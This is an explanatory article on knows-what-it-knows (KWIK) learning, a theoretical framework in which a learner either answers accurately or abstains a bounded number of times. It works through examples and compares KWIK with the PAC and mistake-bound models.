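# Knows-what-it-knows learning: learners that answer accurately or say "I don't know" a bounded number of times

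## The rules a KWIK learner plays by

A knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learner is a machine learning algorithm that must respond to every question with either an accurate answer or "I don't know". It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times in total, even when an adversary chooses the questions. Li, Littman and Walsh, three computer scientists at Rutgers University, introduced the framework in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). They set out to isolate the property that makes certain exploration algorithms work in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. A longer version, with Alexander Strehl as a fourth author, appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2011.

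In supervised learning, an algorithm receives an input x, such as a photograph or a list of measurements, and has to produce the corresponding output y, such as a number or a yes or no. A fixed function, the target, connects inputs to outputs. The learner isn't told which function this is, but it has a set of candidate functions, called the hypothesis class and written H. If the target belongs to H, the problem is realizable. Realizability is a strong assumption, and a KWIK learner's accuracy guarantee depends on it, because the learner can only rule out functions from its list of candidates.

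Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and H contains ten functions, one for each threshold t from 1 to 10. Function t gives yes for any number at or above t and no for the rest. Once the learner has seen that 7 is a yes and 3 is a no, only the thresholds 4, 5, 6 and 7 are consistent with every answer so far. These four make up the version space. All four give yes on the input 8, so the learner can answer safely without having identified the target. On the input 5, thresholds 4 and 5 give yes while 6 and 7 give no, and the learner can't tell from the data which answer is right.

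The best-known formal definition of learning is the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner gets a batch of inputs labelled with their correct outputs, then predicts the outputs for new inputs. All the inputs come from the same fixed probability distribution, which the learner need not know. "Approximately" means that the predictor may be wrong on a small fraction ε of new inputs. "Probably" means that the whole procedure may fail with a small probability δ, for instance because the training batch was unrepresentative. PAC theory concerns how many labelled examples the learner needs to reach a given ε and δ. The guarantee no longer holds if later inputs come from a different distribution.

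Nick Littlestone's 1987 mistake-bound model is a model of online learning that assumes no distribution over inputs. An adversary picks the inputs one at a time, and the learner must answer each before seeing the next. It receives the correct label whenever it errs. The mistake bound is the most errors it can make over the entire sequence, however long. The bound does not limit when the errors occur, because an adversary can present a million easy inputs before a hard one. A learner with a mistake bound of 5 may make its fifth mistake at any point, or never, and its wrong answers can't be told apart from its right ones until the correction arrives.

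### Where the framework came from

An agent that acts on its own predictions needs to know beforehand which ones are accurate. By the early 2000s several reinforcement-learning algorithms did this, with proofs that the agent would behave badly on only a limited number of time steps. One of them, Rmax, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, estimates separately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, tracks which estimates rest on enough data, and steers the agent towards the parts of its world where it still has little data. Li and colleagues concluded that the learning component of such an algorithm must make only accurate predictions but may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, ideally bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

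"Knows What It Knows: A Framework for Self-Aware Learning" describes several settings where KWIK learning could be useful. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. A KWIK learner could choose the better of two options if it has learned both payoffs, and an unfamiliar one otherwise. Other possible uses are anomaly detection, active learning (in which the learner chooses which examples it wants labels for), and tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

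### Three paths and one undetermined cost

The motivating example for KWIK learning is a small navigation problem. An agent repeatedly travels from a start node to a goal node by one of three paths. Each edge has a vector of three entries, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of that vector with a weight vector w = [1, 2, 0], which the agent can't see. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so an edge marked [0, 1, 1] costs 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2.) The agent observes the true cost of every edge it crosses. Its task is to minimize the number of trips on which it doesn't take the lowest-cost path.

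All three paths include four edges marked [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 apiece. The top path adds two edges marked [0, 0, 1], the middle path a single edge marked [1, 0, 0], and the bottom path one edge marked [0, 1, 1] and one marked [0, 0, 0]. That makes 12 for the top path, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom. (Li and colleagues give the bottom path as 15 when they introduce the example and as 14 when they work through it. The edge vectors yield 14, and the bottom path is the worst either way.)

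An agent that starts with no information might reasonably assume that all edges cost the same and take the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It observes [1, 1, 1] with cost 3 four times and [1, 0, 0] with cost 1 once. It then fits a weight vector to these observations by least squares regression. A natural result is [1, 1, 1], which reproduces all five costs exactly. Under these weights the predicted path costs are 14, 13 and 14, so the agent takes the middle path again and collects the same five observations. Its estimate therefore never changes, and every trip costs 1 more than the best path would.

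The regression already fit the data perfectly, so a better fit wouldn't have helped. The observations fix the first weight at 1 and the sum of the other two at 2, so any vector of the form [1, 2 − c, c] matches them. Under all of these vectors, the middle path costs 13 and the bottom path 14, while the top path costs 12 + 2c. The agent's path, the middle one, is therefore best if c is at least one half and wrong if c is smaller. The regression set c to 1, which gives the smallest sum of squared weights, but the true value is 0.

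A learner can instead work out which costs the data determine. After the first trip, it knows that the middle path costs 13. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and an edge marked [0, 0, 0] must cost nothing. The learner can therefore tell that the bottom path costs 14 without the agent visiting it. It returns "I don't know" for [0, 0, 1], because no linear combination of the vectors seen so far produces it. To plan, the agent provisionally sets that unknown cost to zero, which is safe if costs can't be negative, because zero is then the lowest possible cost. The top path now appears to cost 12, so the agent tries it on the second trip, observes that [0, 0, 1] does cost 0, and can solve for all three weights. From then on it takes the optimal path.

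If c had been 1, the top path would have cost 14, and the agent would have gone back to the middle path after wasting one trip. In general, on each trip the agent either follows a cheapest path or learns the cost of a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones (not a weighted sum of them). At most d vectors of length d can be linearly independent, so the agent takes at most d suboptimal trips.

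### The protocol and the definition

Li and colleagues describe a run of a KWIK learner as a game between the learner and its environment.

1. Both sides know the hypothesis class H and two parameters, ε and δ.
2. The environment picks the target function h\*, as unhelpfully as it likes.
3. In each round the environment picks an input x, again adversarially, and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "I don't know". Outputting ⊥ is an abstention.
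5. If the learner predicts, ŷ must lie within ε of the true output y = h\*(x). A single prediction outside that margin makes the entire run a failure.
6. If the learner abstains, it gets an observation z of the output. In the noise-free case z is y itself. In the noisy cases z may be a 1 or a 0, with y as the probability of a 1, or it may be y plus a random error that averages out to zero.

The 2011 article separates these rules of play from the test of success. A learner KWIK-learns the class H if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it meets two requirements at once with probability at least 1 − δ over a whole run:

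- **Accuracy.** If h\* belongs to H, every output other than ⊥ is within ε of h\*(x).
- **Sample complexity.** The total number of abstentions is at most B(ε, δ), a function that grows polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and a measure of the size of H, such as the number of weights in a linear function.

A learner could trivially meet the accuracy requirement alone by always abstaining, or the limit on abstentions alone by always answering. Neither requirement limits computing time, though Li and colleagues point out that one can add such a limit, as theorists do for the PAC and mistake-bound models.

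In KWIK learning, ε is the largest error allowed in each answer, whereas in the PAC model it is the share of inputs a predictor may get wrong. If outputs are real numbers and ε is 0.05, an answer of 2.97 counts as accurate when the true answer is 3. If outputs are yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, any ε below 1 requires every answer to be exactly right.

A KWIK learner must keep its total chance of ever giving an inaccurate answer below δ, over a run of any length. This is stricter than requiring each answer to be probably accurate. If each confident answer were correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the learner would get through a thousand of them without an error only about four times in 100,000. The learner is allowed some chance of error because observations may be noisy. A fair coin sometimes lands heads ten times in a row, and no learner can rule out being misled by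 such a streak. Without noise, this allowance is often unnecessary. In the navigation problem, the learner abstains at most three times, once for each independent vector, whatever the values of ε and δ.

The KWIK bound B(ε, δ) limits how many times a learner may abstain but not when, just as a mistake bound does for errors. A learner with two abstentions left may use them in the next two rounds or after a million easy questions.

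### Why the rules are so strict

KWIK allows adversarial inputs because of how its learners are meant to be used. In the navigation problem, the edges the agent observes depend on the path it takes, which depends on what it has learned so far, so there is no fixed input distribution for a PAC guarantee to cover. The bad estimate [1, 1, 1] correctly predicts every edge the agent meets on the middle path, and fails only on the edges it leads the agent to avoid. Modelling how a learner's behaviour shapes its own data would be hard, so Li and colleagues instead require the bound to hold for every sequence of inputs, including those that depend on what the learner did earlier. The adversary in their protocol is therefore adaptive, which means it can pick each input after seeing the learner's behaviour so far. An oblivious adversary, which fixes all the inputs beforehand, is weaker.

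The adversary covers the worst case, which includes an ordinary environment that happens to give the learner unhelpful inputs. The bound may therefore be pessimistic for an agent whose inputs are easier to learn from.

A KWIK learner receives a label only after it abstains, so the number of abstentions is also the number of labels it needs. It can't use its confident answers to test itself, because a wrong answer brings no correction and the learner may repeat the error indefinitely. It therefore needs grounds for an answer before giving it, and can't guess and adjust as a learner under a mistake bound can. A real agent often gets more feedback than this. In the navigation problem, for example, the traveller sees the cost of every edge it crosses, including the ones it had already predicted. A KWIK learner can ignore the extra feedback, and its guarantee still holds.

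If the target lies outside H, the learner must still keep to its bound on abstentions, but its answers no longer have to be accurate. Accuracy can't be required because the learner's deductions assume that the target is in H. If edge costs in the navigation problem weren't a weighted sum of the vector's entries, the inference that [0, 1, 1] must cost 2 could be false. Li and colleagues don't explain why the bound must still hold, but their own constructions need it to. One of them runs several learners side by side, each with a different hypothesis class, when only one of the classes may contain the target. The combined learner abstains whenever any component that hasn't been ruled out does, so if a component with the wrong class could abstain forever, the combined learner could too.

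Under this clause, a learner whose target lies outside its class can satisfy the definition while giving confident wrong answers with no sign of error, which is the failure the framework was meant to prevent. The protection against undetected error therefore depends on the assumption that H contains the target. Li and colleagues recognized this difficulty and left open how to adapt KWIK learning to targets outside the hypothesis class.

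### KWIK beside the two older models

| | PAC | Mistake bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inputs | A fixed probability distribution | An adversary | An adversary |
| When labels arrive | In an initial training batch | After each mistake | After each abstention |
| What the learner may do when unsure | Guess, within an overall error rate of ε | Guess, and take the correction | Abstain |
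| What the theory counts | Labelled examples | Mistakes | Abstentions |

Li and colleagues describe KWIK as combining the adversarial inputs of the mistake-bound model with the PAC model's ban on mistakes. But KWIK is stricter about mistakes than either model, because it allows none, whereas a PAC learner may be wrong on a fraction ε of new inputs.

The conversions between learning models show how strict KWIK is. A KWIK learner for yes/no questions becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses whenever it would have abstained. It can only err on those rounds, and it still learns the label each time because a guess that isn't corrected must be right. A mistake-bound learner can be converted into a PAC learner. Neither conversion works in reverse for every class. Thresholds on the real line, for example, are easy to learn in the PAC model, but an adversary can force unlimited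 mistakes by always asking about a point in the interval where the threshold could still lie. The obstacle to converting mistake-bound learners into KWIK learners is often the number of abstentions, since some classes that can be learned with few mistakes require exponentially many.

Earlier models also let a learner decline to answer. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) links KWIK to "reliable learning", an idea from 1988, and places it at the opposite end of a scale from online learning. Online learning allows no abstentions, KWIK allows no misclassifications, and a model that permits a limited number of errors falls between them. Among the online models that Li and colleagues compared with their own, the nearest are selective sampling and label-efficient prediction. Both request labels at random, with a probability that changes over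 time, and their guarantees limit the expected number of mistakes and requests. Because these guarantees permit some mistakes, the algorithms don't meet KWIK's requirements as they stand. "Sleeping experts" can also abstain, but they need not learn anything from the rounds they sit out. In the "apple tasting" model, the learner sees the true label only when it predicts one particular answer, as one learns whether an apple is good only by biting it. That prediction can also serve as a request for information, and an observer can't tell which the learner intends. A KWIK learner uses a separate symbol, ⊥, to request information.

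## Noise-free answers: predict only when the surviving hypotheses agree

The simplest KWIK learner memorizes the true output for each input it has seen. When an input repeats, it returns the stored output. When an input is new, it abstains, observes the true output, and stores it. It abstains at most once per input, so its bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs. Memorization works for any function on a finite set of inputs if the observations are noise-free, but the output for one input never helps the learner predict another.

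Enumeration uses the hypothesis class to generalize. The learner stores the version space, which starts as all of H. For each input, it computes the output of every surviving hypothesis. If they all agree, it returns their shared output, which must be right because the target is one of the survivors. If they disagree, it abstains, receives the true output and deletes every hypothesis that gave a different one. Two hypotheses that disagree can't both be right, so each abstention deletes at least one. The target is never deleted, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

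Enumeration also never abstains twice on the same input, because every surviving hypothesis matches the labels already seen, so it abstains at most |X| times. If H contains every possible yes/no function on X, a label for one input gives no information about the others, and enumeration does no better than memorization. The learner can generalize only to the extent that H excludes some functions.

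### One instigator and one peacemaker

Li and colleagues compare the two learners on a bar with n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he comes, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. Each night the learner sees who has come and must predict whether there will be a fight, without knowing who the instigator and the peacemaker are.

An input is a group of patrons, so n patrons give 2ⁿ possible inputs, and memorization may need 2ⁿ abstentions. A hypothesis names one instigator and one peacemaker, so there are n(n − 1) hypotheses, and enumeration needs at most n(n − 1) − 1 abstentions. (Li and colleagues state the bound for this example as n(n − 1), one more than their general formula gives.) These bounds are 1,024 and 89 for 10 patrons, and 1,048,576 and 379 for 20.

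With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses. Ann–Bob is the hypothesis that Ann is the instigator and Bob the peacemaker. Suppose the truth is Bob–Cal.

| Night | Who is there | Hypotheses that predict a fight | Learner's output | What happens | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Bob, Cal | None | No fight | No fight | All six |
| 2 | Ann | Ann–Bob, Ann–Cal | ⊥ | No fight | Bob–Ann, Bob–Cal, Cal–Ann, Cal–Bob |
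| 3 | Ann, Cal | Cal–Bob | ⊥ | No fight | Bob–Ann, Bob–Cal, Cal–Ann |
| 4 | Cal | Cal–Ann | ⊥ | No fight | Bob–Ann, Bob–Cal |
| 5 | Bob | Bob–Ann, Bob–Cal | Fight | Fight | Bob–Ann, Bob–Cal |
| 6 | Ann, Bob | Bob–Cal | ⊥ | Fight | Bob–Cal |

The learner abstains four times and can then predict the outcome for every group. Memorization would have abstained on all six nights, because no group came twice. Enumeration's bound is five abstentions, but night 2 eliminated two hypotheses at once. With three patrons, no run can have more than four abstentions, because any group that divides the original six hypotheses splits them two against four, so the first abstention always eliminates at least two.

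The learner answered correctly on night 1, before it had any data, because a full bar always includes the peacemaker. On night 5 it correctly predicted a fight, although it had never seen Bob alone and still didn't know who the peacemaker was. Li and colleagues draw the general lesson that a KWIK learner can often give valid answers for some inputs before it has learned the function for all of them.

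Bob–Ann and Bob–Cal both fit everything seen so far but make opposite predictions for night 6, so either answer could be wrong. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, use this argument to show that a system that must never be wrong gives the most answers possible by predicting only when the surviving hypotheses agree. Balsubramani (2015), in the survey *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, reviews a matching proof for learners that train on a batch of examples. He adds that the proof covers only learners that are certain to make no errors, so a learner allowed a small probability of failure might answer more often.

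### Linear functions

Enumeration's bound is useless when H is infinite, but some infinite classes, such as linear functions of d variables, still have small KWIK bounds. The learner from the navigation problem stores each input on which it abstained, x₁, x₂ and so on, with the observed outputs y₁, y₂ and so on. For a new input x, it tries to find coefficients a₁, a₂, … such that x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … by solving a system of linear equations. If they exist, it returns a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …, which must be the true output whatever the weights are. Otherwise, it abstains and stores the new pair. The stored inputs are always linearly independent, so the learner abstains at most d times, as in the navigation problem.

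The learner still predicts only when all surviving hypotheses agree, although it never lists them. Khani and colleagues prove that all linear functions consistent with the stored data agree on x exactly when x is a linear combination of the stored inputs.

One application is translating questions about geography into database queries. The system represents each phrase as a vector of word counts, and the output is a collection of symbols such as "area" and "OH". Suppose it has been trained on the correct outputs for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". It can work out the output for "area of Ohio" by taking "cities in Ohio", subtracting "cities in Iowa" and adding "area of Iowa". The word counts add up to "area of Ohio", and the same sum on the outputs gives "area" and "OH". These examples don't determine whether the symbol "area" comes from the word "area" or the word "of",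 but the answer is the same either way.

The linear method abstains on some inputs that could be answered using a further restriction. If each word must contribute a whole, non-negative number of each symbol, only four ways of assigning symbols to words fit the three phrases, and all four give "OH" for "Ohio". The linear method also allows negative and fractional contributions, so it has to abstain on "Ohio", which isn't a linear combination of the three phrases. Ignoring a true restriction can add abstentions, because the extra candidates may disagree, but it can't cause an error, because the truth is still among the candidates.

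The linear method was tested on a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. It recovered the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and a complete query for 59%, with no wrong answers. Real questions don't quite fit the model's assumptions, so the theorem didn't guarantee the absence of errors on this dataset. Khani and colleagues also tried requesting a label only for training questions that weren't linear combinations of earlier ones, which is the KWIK learner's rule for abstaining. To answer the same share of the test set, the system then needed half as many labels as it did with randomly chosen questions.

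### Distance to an unknown point

In another example from Li and colleagues, the target function gives the distance from an input point to an unknown fixed point c. In the plane, three abstentions are enough. Suppose c is (3, 4). The learner abstains on the first input, (0, 0), and observes a distance of 5, so c lies on the circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). The second input, (6, 0), is also at distance 5 from c. The two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4), so c is one of those points.

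If the next input is (3, 0), the learner can answer 4, because both candidates are at distance 4. It can also answer at every other point on the line through the first two inputs, since the two candidates are mirror images across that line. The candidates disagree on any input off the line. For example, (0, 4) is at distance 3 from one and about 8.5 from the other, so the learner abstains a third time, observes 3 and identifies c.

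Because a KWIK learner doesn't choose its inputs, it must handle degenerate ones, such as an adversary's endless supply of points on that one line. A learner that stopped abstaining after three distinct inputs, on the grounds that three circles fix a point, would be wrong, because three circles centred on one line can all cross at the same two points. The correct learner keeps both candidates, answers every question along the line and abstains if it gets a point off the line.

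The general case reduces to linear regression. In d dimensions, the squared distance from x to c equals ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The learner knows ‖x‖², so it can subtract it from the squared observation. The remainder, −2c·x + ‖c‖², is a linear function of d + 1 variables (the d coordinates of x and an extra entry that always equals 1), so the linear learner handles it with at most d + 1 abstentions. If a point lies on the line through two earlier inputs, its vector of d + 1 entries is a linear combination of theirs, so the algebra permits the same answers as the circles in the example above.

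They can differ when c lies on the line itself. If c is (3, 0), the circles around (0, 0) and (6, 0) touch at a single point, so two observations identify c. The linear learner would still abstain on (3, 4) because it treats the constant ‖c‖² as a free weight, independent of c. This extra abstention doesn't change the worst case, which is still d + 1.

### Testing agreement without listing the hypotheses

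Enumeration has to check that all the surviving hypotheses agree, and there may be far too many to list. If a rule can require each of 30 yes/no attributes to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, there are 3³⁰ possible rules, or about 200 trillion. Balsubramani calls this the method's major drawback, since storing the version space can take exponential memory.

Sometimes a learner needs to store only the most extreme surviving hypotheses. If the thresholds 4, 5, 6 and 7 survive, it can keep just 4 and 7, because whenever those two agree on a number, 5 and 6 agree with them. Tom Mitchell's version-space algorithm (1982) works this way, and *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes how the algorithm's upper and lower boundaries move as examples arrive. But for many simple classes, the size of these boundaries grows exponentially with the number of examples, according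 to *Version spaces and the consistency problem* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 2004).

A learner can store the labelled examples instead of the hypotheses. Given a new input, it searches for a hypothesis that fits all the examples and answers yes on the new input, then for one that fits them and answers no. If it finds only one of the two, the surviving hypotheses agree and it predicts their answer. For example, suppose the hypotheses are thresholds, and 7 is labelled yes and 3 is labelled no. The learner finds no fitting threshold that makes 8 a no, so it predicts yes. For 5, it finds a fitting threshold for each answer, so it says "I don't know". Each new input takes two searches, however many hypotheses survive.

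The difficulty then lies in the search for a hypothesis in the class that fits a given set of labelled examples. Deciding whether one exists is called the consistency problem. Hirsh and colleagues showed that efficient reasoning with version spaces is possible if and only if the consistency problem has an efficient algorithm. Such an algorithm exists for halfspaces, the rules that divide a space in two with a flat boundary.

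Finding even one consistent whole-number word assignment in the setting of Khani and colleagues is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm is always fast. Allowing fractions makes the problem tractable. The system solves one linear program during training and picks two consistent assignments, the second at random from a small ball around the first. It answers a question only if both give the same output. This suffices because, if the consistent assignments disagree about a question, those that match the first assignment on it form a slice of zero volume, which a random pick misses with probability 1.

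Smirnov, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Nalbantov, in *Unanimous Voting using Support Vector Machines*, tried the two-search test on seven public datasets. They ran the searches with a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the widest gap between two groups of points. The method classified between 41% and 85% of cases, depending on the dataset and settings, and made no errors. An ordinary support vector machine, which had to classify every case, was right on 73% to 94% of them. The lack of errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Smirnov and colleagues chose the settings that gave the widest coverage on the same held-out cases they used to report results.

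### What one wrong label does

Enumeration deletes a hypothesis after a single contradiction, so one wrong label can delete the true hypothesis. Suppose the inputs are again the numbers from 1 to 10, the true threshold is 5 and the learner first abstains on 7. The correct label is yes, but a recording error turns it into no. Only thresholds 8, 9 and 10 survive. All three give no on 5, 6 and 7, so the learner wrongly answers no to each instead of abstaining.

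The KWIK learner won't discover the error, because it receives labels only when the surviving hypotheses disagree. A learner that received a label for every input would soon see a 6 marked yes and find that no hypothesis fits. When outputs are yes or no, disagreement means that some survivors give each answer. At least one therefore fits whichever label arrives, so the version space never becomes empty. Li and colleagues' algorithm checks for an empty version space, but the check can detect a problem only if there are more than two possible outputs. In the example, the learner may abstain on 9 and 8, receive correct labels for both and settle permanently on threshold 8.

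If the learner knows that at most k labels will be wrong, it can delete a hypothesis only after k + 1 contradictions. The true hypothesis then always survives, and the learner abstains at most (k + 1)(|H| − 1) + k times. For the bar with 10 patrons, allowing one wrong label raises this bound from 89 to 179. Khani and colleagues apply the same principle by keeping every word assignment that makes at most a set number of errors on the training data. Their guarantee still holds, but the system answers fewer questions as that number rises.

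## What sets the number of abstentions, and how it compares with mistakes

With correct labels, enumeration abstains at most |H| − 1 times, but some classes require fewer abstentions. In the bar example with three patrons, |H| − 1 is five, yet no sequence of nights forces more than four abstentions. The exact worst-case count for a class, K(H), is the most abstentions an adversary can force from the best learner that never errs, when answers are noise-free. For yes/no questions, K(H) is the length of the longest sequence of inputs that meets a simple condition.

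### Deriving K(H)

A learner that must never err has to abstain whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree, as on night 6 at the bar. If it also abstains when they agree, the label rules out none of them.

Two error-free learners that see the same inputs have the same version space, even if one abstains more often. Enumeration abstains only where the hypotheses in that space disagree, so it abstains as few times as any error-free learner can on every sequence of inputs, not only the worst one.

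The failure probability δ in the KWIK definition changes little here. A learner that makes no random choices can't benefit from it when labels are noise-free, because for a given target and sequence of inputs it either always makes an error or never does. A randomized learner can abstain slightly less often. If exactly one of N points is a yes, for example, the learner can secretly pick a random share δ of the points before the run and answer no on them without evidence. The one yes is among them with probability δ, and the learner avoids about δN abstentions.

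Now fix a target h\* and let x₁, x₂, …, xₘ be the inputs on which the learner abstains, in order. At each xᵢ the survivors disagree, and h\* is one of them, so at least one other survivor gives the opposite answer. Call it the rival hᵢ. Because it has survived, it matches the target on every earlier input in the list:

hᵢ(xⱼ) = h\*(xⱼ) for every j < i, and hᵢ(xᵢ) ≠ h\*(xᵢ).

Conversely, if a class contains a target and rivals that meet this condition, an adversary can force m abstentions by presenting x₁ to xₘ in order. When xᵢ arrives, h\* and hᵢ both fit all the labels so far but disagree on xᵢ, so every error-free learner abstains. K(H) is therefore the length of the longest such sequence, over all targets in the class.

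In the bar example, the target was Bob–Cal, meaning that Bob was the instigator and Cal the peacemaker. The learner abstained on four groups: Ann alone, Ann and Cal, Cal alone, and Ann and Bob. One possible set of rival hypotheses for these groups is Ann–Bob, Cal–Bob, Cal–Ann and Bob–Ann, respectively. Each rival predicts the wrong outcome for its own group and the right outcome for every earlier group.

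K(H) is at most |X|, because the inputs in such a sequence are all different, and at most |H| − 1, because the rivals differ from one another and from the target. These are the two limits for enumeration.

An adaptive adversary has no advantage over an oblivious one in this setting. The oblivious adversary can choose the worst sequence before the run, and every error-free learner will abstain on every input in it.

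The number of abstentions can depend heavily on the order of the inputs, however. Take the N threshold functions on the numbers 1 to N, each of which gives yes from its threshold upward. Add a function that gives no everywhere, for N + 1 functions in total, and let it be the target. If the adversary asks about 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, each no eliminates only the threshold at that number, and the learner abstains N times. If the adversary starts with N, the first no eliminates every threshold, and the learner abstains only once.

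### Guessing instead of abstaining

If a KWIK learner for yes/no questions guesses whenever it would have abstained, the number of mistakes is at most the number of abstentions it replaced, because only its guesses can be wrong. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the learner's failure probability is δ.

The best possible mistake bound for a class of yes/no functions is called its Littlestone dimension. It is never larger than K(H), the best possible bound on abstentions, because a KWIK learner can be converted to one that guesses whenever it would have said "I don't know". It can be far smaller, because the converted learner guesses arbitrarily, while a better learner chooses guesses that rule out many hypotheses when they are wrong. For example, a learner can predict whatever the majority of the surviving hypotheses predict. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of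 them, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give recursive formulas that locate the difference precisely. For a finite version space V, let V₊ be the hypotheses that survive if the label of x is yes, and V₋ those that survive if it is no. Write L for the most mistakes and K for the most abstentions that an adversary can force. Both are zero when only one hypothesis is left. Otherwise:

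L(V) = 1 + the largest value, over x, of min{L(V₊), L(V₋)}

K(V) = 1 + the largest value, over x, of max{K(V₊), K(V₋)}

Here x ranges over the inputs on which V disagrees. The formulas differ only in that the one for mistakes takes a minimum where the one for abstentions takes a maximum. A good guesser predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the harder remaining problem, so the adversary can cause an error only by choosing the opposite label, which leaves the easier one. When a learner abstains, there is no prediction to contradict, so the adversary can choose the label that leaves the harder problem.

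The numbers 1 to 7 have eight possible thresholds, including the one that labels every number no. Against a learner that always guesses, the adversary does best by asking about 4, because either label leaves four thresholds. The next question leaves two and the third leaves one, so the learner makes three mistakes. Against a learner that abstains, the adversary asks about 1 and labels it no, which leaves seven thresholds, then continues upwards and forces seven abstentions. With a million numbers, the totals are 19 mistakes and a million abstentions.

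### Exponentially many abstentions against a handful of mistakes

The two counts can also diverge for classes that are not ordered like thresholds. Suppose a machine has n switches and starts only if certain ones are on. The learner sees a setting of the switches and must predict whether the machine will start, without knowing which switches are required. This kind of rule is called a monotone conjunction. There are 2ⁿ possible rules, because each switch is either required or irrelevant.

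A guesser can learn the rule with at most n mistakes. It begins with a list of all n switches and predicts a start exactly when every listed switch is on. The list always includes every required switch, so the guesser never wrongly predicts a start. It errs only when the machine starts even though a listed switch is off. That switch can't be required, so the guesser deletes it, and each mistake therefore removes at least one switch from the list. No learner can guarantee fewer than n mistakes, because the adversary can turn off one switch at a time while leaving the others on. Each such setting tests a different switch, and the earlier answers give no information about it.

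Now suppose all n switches are required, and an error-free learner sees every setting except the one with all switches on, starting with the fewest switches on. With three switches, A, B and C, the run is as follows.

| Switches on | A surviving rule that predicts a start | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Requires no switches | No start |
| A | Requires A | No start |
| B | Requires B | No start |
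| C | Requires C | No start |
| A, B | Requires A and B | No start |
| A, C | Requires A and C | No start |
| B, C | Requires B and C | No start |

The learner abstains all seven times, and each label eliminates one rule. The same argument works for any n. For a given setting S, the rival rule requires exactly the switches that are on in S, so it predicts a start on S. Every earlier setting has at least one of those switches off, because it differs from S and has no more switches on. The rival therefore predicts no start for each earlier setting, as the target does.

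The adversary forces 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions in this way, which is |H| − 1, the maximum for any class of this size. That is seven abstentions against three mistakes for n = 3, and 1,048,575 against 20 for n = 20. Li and colleagues used conjunctions in 2008 to show that KWIK learning can be exponentially harder than learning with few mistakes. They put the number of abstentions on the order of 2^(n/2), about a thousand for n = 20, and their 2011 article gives a stronger bound.

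The guesser would have made no mistakes on the adversary's sequence, because its default prediction, that the machine won't start, was right every time. In the mistake-bound model, only wrong predictions count, whereas in KWIK learning every "I don't know" counts, even when a guess would have been right.

The large number of abstentions comes from the order of the questions as well as from the rule. If the adversary had begun with the settings that have one switch off, the learner would have needed only n labels, since each label shows whether that switch is required.

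### Four classes compared

The VC dimension of a class (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) determines roughly how many labelled examples a PAC learner needs. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. For any class, the VC dimension is at most the mistake bound, which is at most K(H).

| Class of functions | VC dimension | Best mistake bound | K(H) |
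|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point functions on N points | 1 | 1 | N − 1 |
| Thresholds on N points | 1 | ⌊log₂(N + 1)⌋ | N |
| Parities on n bits | n | n | n |
| Monotone conjunctions on n variables | n | n | 2ⁿ − 1 |

(The symbols ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the table assumes at least two points.)

A single-point function gives yes on one point and no on all the others. A learner that guesses no on every new point makes one mistake, when the special point first appears. A learner that must never err has to say "I don't know" on each new point until it has found the special one or ruled out all the points but one. Balsubramani describes this for strings of n bits, where the worst case is 1 mistake for the first learner and 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions for the second. He calls the demand for certainty "excessively strong" in such cases.

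On an infinite set of points, the mistake bound for single-point functions is still 1, but K(H) is infinite. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove more generally that if a function may mark up to l exceptional points in an infinite set, the best mistake bound is l, but no finite number of abstentions guarantees zero mistakes. The adversary can keep showing unexceptional points, and the learner can never be sure that the next one will be unexceptional too.

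Parities have no gap between abstentions and mistakes. A parity function uses some of the n bits and outputs yes if an odd number of those bits are 1. The learner doesn't know which bits the function uses, but it can combine labels as the linear learner combines costs, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. If 110 is a yes and 011 is a no, then 101 must be a yes, because adding the first two strings bit by bit gives 101, and adding odd to even gives odd. The learner abstains only on strings that aren't sums of earlier ones, and there can be at most n of these. There are 2ⁿ parities, as many as monotone conjunctions, so the size of a class doesn't determine how many abstentions it needs.

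### The eluder dimension

The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension each measure, with a single number, how hard a class is to learn. In 2008, Li and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a similar dimension could yield KWIK bounds. They knew of none, so they collected examples of learnable classes instead.

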